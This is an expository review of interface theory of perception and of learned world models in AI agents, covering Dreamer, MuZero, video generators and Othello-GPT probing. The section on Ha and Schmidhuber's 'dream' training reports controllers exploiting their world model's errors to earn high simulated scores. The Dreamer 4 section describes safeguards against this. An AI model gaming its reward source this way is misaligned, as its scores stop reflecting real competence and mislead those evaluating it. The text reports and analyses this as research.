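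Two goals can be enough to produce a veridical colouring. In a second set of simulations, each run had two payoff functions. When the two curves overlapped almost completely, 90% of runs ended with an interface. At about 50% overlap, 91% ended with a veridical colouring, and at about 10% overlap, all of them did. That last result is probably partly due to the shape of the curves. Broad curves can overlap so little only if they peak towards opposite ends of the range, where one boundary between the peaks works for both goals.

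Berke and colleagues conclude that human perception is probably highly veridical, because we have so many goals. They allow that interface theory may suit a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one goal for its ball of dung. But an agent with the winning colouring in the simulations can tell only whether a quantity is low or high, and cannot tell 1 from 5. Hoffman and Singh doubted that having more goals can favour keeping the order of quantities. The simulations show that it can, but they provide little evidence about how finely an animal would perceive that order.

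Berke and colleagues published their code and data. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues report that Mattes (2026) has since used them, and they cite Mattes, along with Angelucci and colleagues, on the role of environmental change in the debate.

### If goals could change what an agent sees

The agents in these simulations can change what they do from one goal to the next, but not what they see. Psychologists call this kind of perception cognitively impenetrable. The most familiar evidence that human perception works this way comes from visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer, in which two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. Hundreds of experiments seemed to show the opposite, including one in which people wearing heavy backpacks judged hills to be steeper. But the effect vanished when later experimenters gave people a different reason for wearing the backpack, which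 suggests that the original participants were responding to what they thought the study was about.

Whether goals can alter perception is still controversial, and Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on the answer. If goals could alter perception, the frog might see very fresh and very salty water as alike while laying eggs but as different when hungry. The single-goal result would then apply to each goal separately, and every percept could be an interface.

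Hoffman, Singh and Prakash suggested having several representations, but this helps interface theory less than it seems to if all the representations are available at once. Suppose the frog always has one percept for whether a pool suits eggs and another for whether it contains food. Fresh water then looks bad for eggs and good for food, while very salty water looks bad for both. Together, the two interfaces distinguish fresh water from very salty water, which the egg-laying interface alone does not. The frog would lose this distinction only if it switched between the interfaces and never had both at once.

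Whether the assumption holds for an artificial network depends on the network's design. If the network encodes an image before receiving a question about it, the same encoding has to serve every question. If the question comes first, the encoding can vary with the question, which weakens the argument from many goals.

### Which distinctions a mix of tasks requires

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a paper from 2026, gives a mathematical account of what a fixed encoding should keep. An agent faces tasks drawn from some mix. For each task, it has to estimate the payoff of the state it is in, and it knows only its percept. The best estimate is the average payoff of the states that could have caused that percept, weighted by their probability. The cost of an encoding is the squared error of these estimates, averaged over states and tasks:

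*R* = ½ Σₓ [1/π(*C*ₓ)] Σ π(*w*₁) π(*w*₂) σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂).

Here *C*ₓ is the group of states that cause percept *x*, and π is the probability of a state or group. The inner sum runs over all pairs of states in the group and counts each pair in both orders. σ² is the squared difference between the two states' payoffs, averaged over the tasks. Merging two states increases the loss if any of the tasks gives them different payoffs.

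Take two equally likely pools that are equally good for eggs. One has no larvae, so its payoff for food is 0, and the other has plenty, so its payoff is 1. If the frog lays eggs and looks for food equally often, σ² is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. An encoding that merges the pools has a single group with probability 1, and its cost is

½ × 2 × (½ × ½) × ½ = 0.125.

When the frog is looking for food, its best estimate is ½, which is wrong by ½ in either pool. Its squared error is therefore ¼ on half of the tasks and zero on the others.

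With four equally common kinds of pool, we can see which distinctions the frog needs.

| Pool | Payoff for eggs | Payoff for food |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 1 |
| Slightly brackish | 1 | 0 |
| Brackish | 1 | 0 |
| Very salty | 0 | 0 |

The slightly brackish and brackish pools have the same payoffs on both tasks, so the frog loses nothing by merging them. Any other merger would reduce its payoff. The frog needs three percepts and would gain nothing from a fourth. In general, Dalla Riva proves that an encoding loses no payoff exactly when it merges only states whose payoffs agree on essentially every task in the mix. He calls such an encoding ecologically veridical. It keeps every distinction the tasks require, and selection does not favor keeping any others.

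Adding a task can increase the number of distinctions an agent needs but never reduce it. The frog would need only two percepts if it did nothing but lay eggs. In the four-state world of Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, an agent with two tasks, naming the first bit and naming the second, needs a different percept for each state, because any coarser encoding leads to mistakes on at least one task.

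An agent with too few percepts has to compromise between its goals. If the frog has only two colours, the encoding with the lowest penalty under Dalla Riva's formula, 0.0625, uses one colour for both fresh and very salty water and the other for the two brackish pools. The best order-preserving encoding separates fresh water from everything else and has a penalty of about 0.083. Adding a second, very different goal therefore does not always make an order-preserving encoding the best one. Whether it does depends on where the payoffs peak and how many percepts are available.

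Dalla Riva also uses "veridical" in a different sense from Berke and colleagues. His theory is about which states an agent can tell apart, and swapping the labels of the percepts does not affect the agent's performance. The frog would do just as well if its three percepts were smells with no natural order. The original simulation could not show this difference because it used only two colours, which can hardly be in the wrong order. Anderson argued that an animal's percept of saltiness should rise with the amount of salt. On Dalla Riva's account, that would be an advantage only if some later process used the order, for instance to estimate the value of an unfamiliar pool from the nearest saltier and less salty pools.

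### Low error without accuracy

A population may never reach the best possible encoding. Dalla Riva proves that in a very large population, selection leads towards the best encoding that mutation can reach from the starting population, which need not be the best overall. Mutation also keeps introducing worse encodings, and selection may be too weak to remove those that merge states with only slightly different payoffs.

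He tested this with simulated agents that had 11 percepts for 11 states, enough to give each state its own. When the tasks strongly distinguished every pair of states, about 63% of agents ended with a different percept for every state. With the other kinds of task mix, in which some pairs differed much less, about 17% or almost none did. Yet the average error was low in every case, and it was highest in the population with the most accurate encodings. Merging two states adds very little error if their payoffs hardly differ, so agents can perform well without making many of the distinctions. We should therefore be careful about inferring an accurate encoding from good performance.

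Dalla Riva presents the fitness-beats-truth theorem as the single-task case of his own theory. The match is only approximate, because the two creatures that Prakash and colleagues compare have the same percepts. His theory applies more directly to Mark's robots. With a single task, distinguishing equally valuable states does no harm, so interfaces estimate payoffs more accurately only when percepts are scarce.

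The theory settles part of the dispute between Hoffman and Berke, at least for agents with a fixed encoding. Selection favours keeping the distinctions that affect some payoff and exerts no pressure to keep or lose the rest. Dalla Riva connects this with Uexküll's Umwelt. A bat and a primate in the same forest canopy have different tasks, so each may perceive everything its own life requires and miss much of what the other perceives. Humans have an unusually wide range of goals, which is a good reason to expect our perception to keep a great deal, but gives no reason to expect it to keep features that have never affected any of those goals.

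The formula for the error doesn't depend on how the encoding arose, so it also applies to a neural network if the network uses one encoding for all its tasks and training reduces this kind of error. The proof about where selection leads doesn't apply, because training changes one network's weights in small steps rather than breeding a population.

### Predicting what happens next

Everything so far concerns the current state of the world. To plan, an agent also needs to predict what its actions will lead to. Some designers build a predictive model into their agents for this purpose. Others have tried to do without one, and some of their agents can handle a wide range of tasks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by continually reacting to what is in front of it.

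Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must nevertheless have learned this kind of predictive model. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. For each state *s*, action *a* and possible next state *s*′, there is a fixed transition probability *P* that taking *a* in *s* leads to *s*′.

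Someone then gives the agent a goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent: for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. According to the theorem, the agent's choices then determine an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability, with

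|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that always does as well as the environment permits, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1 at a goal depth of 51 and √(0.5/200) = 0.05 at a depth of 201. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit at depth 51 rises to about 0.14. An agent can therefore fail quite often and still reveal a good deal about its environment if its goals are long enough.

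The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. We ask it to push the door ten times and to bet, through its first action, on whether the door will open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. If *r* is 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so a good agent bets on more. If *r* is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it switches to that bet. From this switch, an observer can infer that the door opens on between about 26% and 35% of pushes. Longer sequences narrow the range. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the observer can build a complete model of the transitions without looking inside the agent.

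The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Suppose its goal is to be in the next room after one action, and it can try either the door or a window. It needs to know only which is more likely to work, not how likely each is. If the window hardly ever opens, the agent will choose the door whether the door opens 30% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use such an agent's choices to put any useful limit on a transition probability, even if the agent always chooses the best available action.

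The agents in Berke's simulation are like this. They have up to 2,000 goals, but each round ends after a single choice, so they can evolve an order-preserving encoding without learning what leads to what. Having many goals favours a good model of the current state, but goals that take several steps require a model that predicts future states. The theorem about prediction assumes that the agent already observes the true state.

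Even a competent agent may know little about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound on the error at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more experience, the agents managed deeper goals, and the procedure recovered more accurate models. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. This suggests that the procedure may not depend strictly on that assumption, although the environment was very small.

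### Agents that cannot see the true state

Agents often act partly at random, and few can observe everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, for agents with a failure rate below one half. Without that limit, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin. It would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

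Random choices make the guarantee weaker. For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with no failures, the error is then at most about 0.18 at depth 51 and 0.07 at depth 201. For agents that do not act at random, Cifuentes strengthens the result by showing that competence at choosing between just two sequences of sub-goals is enough to recover the transition probabilities, with an error that shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

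The extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so an agent that can't perceive any differences in its environment must still know how the environment behaves. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to true states and have no time limit. A blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually have pushed the door ten times. It needs knowledge only for its first action, when it has to bet on how often the door will open, and it may succeed without ever finding out. The theorem doesn't show how the robot could have acquired that knowledge, and Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the goals rewarded speed.

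It can also fail if the goals refer to observations instead of true states. If all states look the same to an agent, it can achieve every achievable goal of this kind without knowing any transition probability. Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover in less extreme cases. This limits what we can conclude from the theorem about many trained networks. A text predictor, for example, is scored on the text, not on the events the text describes. It may still learn about those events, but a theorem about goals defined by true states does not guarantee that it will.

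### A model in the behaviour or a model in the agent

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves the existence of a model in the agent's policy, the rule that links each goal and history to an action. It does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent could, for example, consist of an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history. An observer could work out the transition probabilities from its choices, just as with the sticky door. But the agent would have no component that represented those probabilities or that it could run forward to predict where an action leads, although whoever filled in the table would have needed the model.

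No real network is large enough to store such a table for a wide range of long goals. A compact internal model that serves all of them would take far less room, so training could plausibly produce one. But this argument relies on storage limits rather than on the theorem, which would be just as true of the table.

The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent might have an accurate model of its environment but plan badly with it, and then its choices would be a poor guide to what it knows. Richens and colleagues point out that a probe of the agent's internal activity might still find the model.

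## Game-playing agents and video generators that predict their surroundings

The theorem that general agents contain world models relies on inferring a predictive model from an agent's choices. Designers built the systems in this section with a network that predicts what comes next, so nobody has to infer one. The information that network keeps depends mostly on which predictions its training scores. Some networks have to predict the next image, others only future rewards, and others abstract features computed from the image.

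### An agent that practised in a dream

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent from three separately trained parts. The first part compresses each frame of a video game into a short code, 32 numbers for a racing game and 64 for a shooting game. During training, a decoder redraws each frame from its code, and the result is scored on how closely it matches the original. The second part, a predictor, takes the current code, its own memory of earlier frames and the agent's action, and produces a probability distribution over the next code. The third part, the controller, chooses actions by taking weighted sums of the code and the predictor's memory. In the racing game, the controller has only 867 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 4.8 million in the other two parts.

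The compressor and predictor learned from 10,000 runs of random driving without receiving the game's score, so the score had no influence on the encoding. Only the controller learned from the score, through an evolutionary algorithm. It averaged 632 points and wobbled on corners when given only the compressor's code, and averaged 906 when also given the predictor's memory, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The controller therefore uses the memory, although the comparison doesn't show which information in it matters. The memory gives the controller some information about what is likely to come next, which a single frame lacks, but the controller does not try out possible futures while driving.

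In the shooting game, the agent has to dodge fireballs for as long as it can, up to 2,100 time steps. For this game, the predictor also learned to predict whether the agent was about to die, so the controller could practise without the game itself. The program starts from a code, the controller chooses an action, and the program draws the next code from the predictor's distribution and feeds it back in, without using any images. Ha and Schmidhuber call this loop a dream. A controller trained only in the dream survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game, well over the 750 needed to solve it, even though the dream could not keep the number of monsters right.

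Early controllers exploited errors in the predictor by moving in patterns that stopped the dream's monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. The predictor had been trained only on random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play rarely produces. An algorithm that searches for high scores in the dream will tend to find those situations when the errors favour the agent. The controller could also read the predictor's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

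To fix this, they made the dream more random by raising a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely next codes come up more often.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the dream | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives for 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers trained in the two lowest-temperature dreams had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the dream was harmless whatever the agent did, so the agent was not really cheating. The predictor treats the future as a mixture of distinct possibilities, such as a monster waiting or firing, and at that setting it never switched to the one in which a fireball appears. Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back and also makes tricks that depend on a precise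 error less reliable. The table does not separate these two effects. Individual runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps around the best average.

Mark's robots could not have had this problem, because the simulation scored them on the cans they actually collected. An agent that practises in its own model gets its score from that model, so it cannot tell a real improvement from an error that raises the score.

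### MuZero and the freedom to be wrong

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero searched through possible moves using the rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, has to learn a substitute for those rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three connected functions. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and produces a new hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes any hidden state and produces a policy (how promising each action is) and a value (the total reward to expect from there on).

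To choose a move, MuZero runs the second function repeatedly to follow many possible sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones. This search takes 800 steps for each move in board games and 50 in Atari games. In training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes the first position, and applies the next five actions that were played. It then compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with those from the record and the search.

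MuZero's training does not require its hidden state to resemble the board, or even to contain enough information to redraw it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about twenty times that of human testers.

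Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain what a model of this kind has to get right. Planning programs estimate how good a state *s* is by looking one step ahead. If *v* gives the value of each possible next state *s*′, the estimate is

*T*[*v*](*s*) = the average of *r* + γ*v*(*s*′),

where *r* is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the average runs over the actions the policy might choose and the states they might lead to. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if it always produces the same estimates as the environment would.

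If a door leads to a red room half the time and to a blue room otherwise, and each room is worth 10 points, then going through the door is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, ignoring the discount. A model in which the door always leads to the red room is wrong half the time, but it also gives 10, so the error doesn't affect the planner's estimate. If we add a task in which the blue room is worth 10 points and the red room nothing, the correct estimate is 5 and the model's is 0, so the model is no longer equivalent to the real environment.

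Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until only the true one is left. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities contain 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free numbers. If the policies cover all five actions, ten independent value functions leave at most 1,000 of those numbers undetermined, and twenty leave none. A model must therefore capture more of the transition probabilities when it has to serve more policies and value functions, much as Dalla Riva's frog needed more percepts when it had more goals.

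The freedom to leave out details is an advantage when an agent has few goals. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, reports that value-equivalent models can ignore whatever is unrelated to the task and can outperform conventional models of the same limited capacity. A small model trained to predict every state as well as possible may use its capacity on details that don't matter to the task.

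How much of this freedom MuZero uses probably depends on the game. A single stone can decide a game of Go, so a hidden state that lost track of the stones would give poor value estimates, but most pixels on an Atari screen never matter. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on two board games and three Atari games, with an added decoder that redraws the observation from the hidden state. The decoder redrew the stones accurately in positions like those from late in training. In the Atari games, it got the outlines roughly right but blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and omitted the ball in Breakout.

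Training also penalized redrawing errors, which pushed the hidden states towards keeping the picture, so we can't conclude that an ordinary MuZero keeps the board. Playing strength changed little overall, so the experiment does show that a hidden state can hold the board without making play much worse. The missing ball isn't good evidence that the Breakout agent lacks information about it. A ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error, and this agent averaged about 359 points, which would be hard to do without any information about the ball.

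### What MuZero's model gets right

Even if a model doesn't have to resemble the world, it should predict rewards correctly. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this in three games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. They trained 20 to 30 agents per game. Starting from states the agents had reached, they compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the game gave.

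The predictions were very accurate over short sequences and grew steadily worse over longer ones, even when the actions came from MuZero's own policy. The errors were also larger for sequences MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how far planning can improve an agent, since the search won't find a better policy if the model undervalues it.

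He and colleagues then removed the search's usual guidance, replacing the policy's suggestions with equal weight on every action and the value estimates with random play inside the model. Planning failed completely in the spacecraft game and in Breakout, and worked only partly in the pole game. When they restored the policy's suggestions, planning improved on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft games, but by much less than planning with the real rules. In the pole game, which they examined more closely, the suggestions kept the search on familiar actions, where the model made smaller errors. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller was not limited in this way, and it exploited its model's errors.

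These results don't necessarily conflict with MuZero's success at Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search with the learned model worked as well as search with the true rules, even with about a hundred times the search time used in training. The policy and value networks still guided that search, and the later study didn't test any board games. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations.

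The hidden states also drift as MuZero runs its model forward. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) found that they can diverge from the states MuZero gets by encoding what really happened. Guei and colleagues saw the same drift in their redrawn pictures. Go boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurred after 20, and Atari pictures deteriorated badly beyond five steps, the furthest that training goes. MuZero can tolerate this because it starts a new search from the real position at every move.

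### Rehearsal in a predicted world

Dreamer is a line of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and others. Its third version, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The agent's internal state must hold enough information to predict the reward and the next state, and for a decoder to redraw the observation. One network then practises choosing actions on imagined sequences 16 steps long, while another estimates the rewards beyond the end of each sequence. Dreamer doesn't look ahead when it acts in the real environment.

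Dreamer uses its internal state both to reconstruct the image and to predict reward. To test which use shapes the state more helpfully, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value signals or the image-reconstruction signal from influencing the encoding on 14 tasks. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal.

That is surprising if we expect payoffs to determine what an agent should perceive. A likely explanation is that rewards are scarce. An agent in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with blocks, may go thousands of steps without reward, but every frame gives it a whole picture to learn from. He and colleagues similarly suggest that richer training signals may help a model generalize when data are limited. Mark's robots could learn from payoff alone because they had few possible colourings and earned rewards constantly.

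Dreamer 4 applies the method to recorded video. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft and their mouse and keyboard actions. One network compresses the frames, and another predicts the next compressed frame from the preceding frames and actions. The agent then practises in the predicted game and doesn't play the real one until its final test.

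Three features of the design make it harder for the agent to exploit the model's errors. The model makes its predictions without information about the agent's current task, so the goal of finding a diamond cannot make the model predict one. The model also keeps learning from ordinary footage, because learning from selected successes would make it too optimistic. Finally, training penalizes the agent for straying far from how people played, which keeps it in situations where the model has seen examples.

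The agent played 1,000 hour-long test games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in seven (0.7%). An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find one. Another agent was built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, and trained to copy the same players. It made an iron pickaxe in only 11% of games. Practice in the predicted world helped most with the hardest items.

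Later systems deal with the model's errors by updating the model along with the agent. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, explains that errors build up along the paths an agent chooses, and that a fixed simulator fails most often in states the agent reaches only after its behavior has changed. World-VLA-Loop, a robot-training system covered in the survey, therefore uses the improved agent's experience to update its model. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) uses imagined outcomes to choose actions rather than to practice. Its single network proposes an action, generates an image of what the agent would see next, and reasons about that image before acting. Craik had a similar use in mind for a small-scale model.

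### Video generators as world simulators

OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo generate video without an agent or reward. People often call them world simulators, and Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) say in *World Models* that Sora set off a debate about whether such systems are world models.

Many video generators use a method called diffusion, in which a network starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until a new video remains. To train the network, a program mixes a real video, or a compressed version of it, with noise, and the network has to recover the original. Its score depends on how close the result is to the real footage. To score well, the network needs some information about how things move, because a ball that jumps across the picture looks unlike the training examples. But an error in an important detail barely affects the score if the detail covers only a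 few pixels.

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, distinguish the ability to produce plausible video from the ability to track the states of things internally. A generator trained on many videos of falling cups could produce a convincing one with no internal variable for the cup's height. Changing the scene and checking whether the video responds correctly is a better test of internal tracking than watching the video alone, which can't settle the question.

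This requires a generator that accepts actions. Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, lets a user move through a generated scene, but the only other control is a general "interact" button. Hafner and colleagues write that such models still struggle with the precise physics of objects. They could not include Genie 3 in their test because it used Minecraft, which needs a full mouse and keyboard.

In that test, a person tried 16 tasks inside each model's generated version of Minecraft, starting from a single image. The tasks included digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back.

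| Model | Tasks completed | Length of video the model can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 0 of 16 | 1.0 seconds |
| Oasis (small) | 0 of 16 | 1.6 seconds |
| Oasis (large) | 5 of 16 | 1.6 seconds |
| Dreamer 4 | 14 of 16 | 9.6 seconds |

When the player placed a few blocks, the large Oasis model soon filled in a big structure that nobody had built. A half-built wall in recorded footage usually gets finished, so this may be a reasonable prediction of how a typical video continues, but it is a bad prediction of what the player's last click would do. Dreamer 4 mostly got the effects of the player's actions right, though items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

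Dreamer 4's only record of the world is the last 9.6 seconds of compressed video. If the player turns away from a house for longer than that, the model is left with whatever traces of the house remain in more recent frames, whereas a game engine would still have the house stored.

Another experiment tested whether a model can apply what it learns about actions in one place to another. Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video from all three of Minecraft's dimensions but supplied the players' actions only for the ordinary Overworld. They then gave it actions in the other two, which look very different. On two measures of similarity to the real video, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that a model gains from having all the actions. So some of what the model learned about the controls did not depend on the scenery.

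All of this evidence comes from Minecraft, whose physics is odd. If you chop away the bottom of a tree, the rest stays in the air. A model that predicts this correctly has learned the game's rules from examples, and it would need other examples to learn the rules of the real world. Hafner and colleagues also trained their model on video of robots, and people could then use the simulated robot to pick up objects and flip over a bowl. These demonstrations are promising, but a success rate on a fixed set of tasks would be stronger evidence.

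### Predicting features instead of pixels

A model that has to redraw a whole scene uses capacity on details such as each leaf on a tree. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed an alternative that doesn't draw anything, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns the visible part of a scene into a list of features, and a predictor estimates the features of a part that is hidden or still to come. The model is scored on how closely these estimates match the features that an encoder computes from the missing part itself. Meta's V-JEPA 2 applies the idea to video. Zidan and colleagues list it among the systems whose large-scale training has produced simulators that robots can use for planning.

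In this kind of training, an encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every scene the same features, so designers need something that forces the features to carry information. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) replaces the decoder in the third version of Dreamer with a score that rewards agreement between the agent's internal state and the features of the current image, and penalizes features that duplicate one another. With the other parts of the model unchanged, it took less computing than the original.

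*Dreamer-CDP* (2026) also drops the decoder and predicts features. It matched the standard Dreamer on Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game where earlier agents without a decoder had done worse. *New paper* (2026), Zenke Lab's announcement of the work, explains that the decoder was dropped because having to redraw the image can make an agent focus on vivid details that are irrelevant to its task.

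So redrawing is evidently not the only way to give an encoder enough to learn from. But feature prediction has its own bias, towards whatever the model can predict. The fluttering of leaves is unpredictable and usually unimportant, so losing it does no harm. A predator's next move may also be hard to predict, but an animal needs to keep track of it to survive.

### Does simulating a scene require rendering it?

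In graphics software, a physics engine works out where everything is, and a separate renderer draws the picture. Psychologists disagree about whether the human imagination works this way too. *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy* (Luo, Gao and Deng, 2025) presents Balaban and Ullman's case that it does, and argues against it.

The main evidence that simulation is separate from mental imagery comes from aphantasia, the inability to form mental images at will. People with aphantasia often do about as well as others at mental rotation, the task of judging whether one shape is a rotated version of another. Most people take longer the further they have to rotate the shape, which suggests that they simulate the rotation. If people can do this without mental images, then the simulation doesn't seem to require them.

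Luo and colleagues reply that people with aphantasia may have the same detailed perceptual information as everyone else and lack only the conscious experience of it. They cite evidence that the brain's pathways for spatial action and object recognition interact closely. They also cite a study of 12 people who developed aphantasia after brain damage. All 12 had damage in regions connected to an area involved in visual imagery, and the study found no significant damage in the prefrontal areas that Luo and colleagues think monitor perceptual information. They conclude that AI systems will need detailed perceptual information to reason well about space.

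The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Luo and colleagues accept that rendering itself may contribute nothing directly to spatial reasoning. The main dispute is over how much detail a simulation needs, which studies of aphantasia can't easily measure.

Artificial systems show more clearly that simulation can work without rendering, though they don't settle whether this is true of people. Ha and Schmidhuber's dream ran entirely on codes, with no images. MuZero plans without drawing a board. The third version of Dreamer uses its decoder to shape the encoding, but its imagined sequences consist of internal states that don't need to be turned into pictures. A system can therefore learn from rendering and then simulate without it. In Dreamer 4 and similar video models, rendering and simulation are hard to separate because the model's only state is a sequence of compressed pictures.

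### Interfaces, simulations and both

In any of these systems, an encoding that leaves things out is an interface in Hoffman's sense only if usefulness shaped what it leaves out. The compressor in Ha and Schmidhuber's agent failed to preserve the number of monsters because monsters occupy few pixels, though the number might well have mattered to the agent.

| System | What training scores | How it uses predictions | Did payoff shape the encoding? |
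|---|---|---|---|
| Mark's robots | Points for cans | It makes none | Yes |
| Ha and Schmidhuber's agent | Redrawn frames and next codes | As an extra input, and for practice | No |
| MuZero | Rewards, values and policies | To look ahead before each move | Yes |
| Dreamer, third version | Redrawn observations, next states and rewards | For practice | Partly |
| Dreamer 4 | Compressed video, then also actions and rewards | For practice | Slightly |
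| Sora and Veo | Realistic video | To produce video | No |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features of missing video | For robot planning | No |

MuZero is the clearest case of a system with both an interface and a model that can run forward. Mark's robots have an interface but make no predictions, while Ha and Schmidhuber's agent makes predictions without an interface. An interface may still preserve the world's structure where payoffs depend on it. In Go, for example, MuZero probably has to represent much of the board.

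It is less certain whether MuZero's forward runs are simulations in the strict sense. MuZero's training makes its predicted states useful for predicting future rewards, values and moves, but doesn't require each state to represent a position on the board. In the example of the two rooms, a model that always predicted the red room would predict the payoff exactly, but it would simulate a world in which nobody ever entered the blue room.

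Dreamer 4 comes closer to simulating the game itself, since its predicted frames have to match what a player would see. Its errors are also easier to recognize, because anyone can see an inventory item change for no reason. A generator that accepts no actions, such as one that only turns a written description into a clip, can show one way a scene might look over time, but not what would have happened if someone had caught the cup.

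## Networks trained on Othello moves, taxi routes and orbits

A network can be trained to predict the next move in a board game or the next turn in a taxi route without being shown the board or the street map. It gets no pictures or rewards, and its designers give it no special component for storing the state of the world. But the board and the map limit what can come next, so keeping track of them would help the network predict. Researchers have tested whether networks do this or find a simpler way to make the same predictions.

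### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. Suppose a row contains one of the player's discs, then two of the opponent's, then an empty square. The player can place a disc on the empty square and flip the opponent's two discs. If the disc beside the empty square belonged to the player instead, this row would not make the move legal.

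In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of symbols, one for each square played. The symbols did not indicate that C4 is next to B4, or even that there was a board. In new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

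Memorization cannot explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another network without the games that began with a particular one of the four. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer misread about 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the network's activity, misread more than 20% of squares at every layer.

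To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed its internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the change at each later layer because those layers could otherwise restore the original disc from earlier activity. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 for the unedited predictions. Edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. So the network has an internal representation of the board that it uses to predict moves, although Gupta and Pruthi argue that tracking states in this way does not amount to human-level understanding.

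### Mine and theirs

The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to classify each disc as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, whereas linear probes for black and white never got above about 75%.

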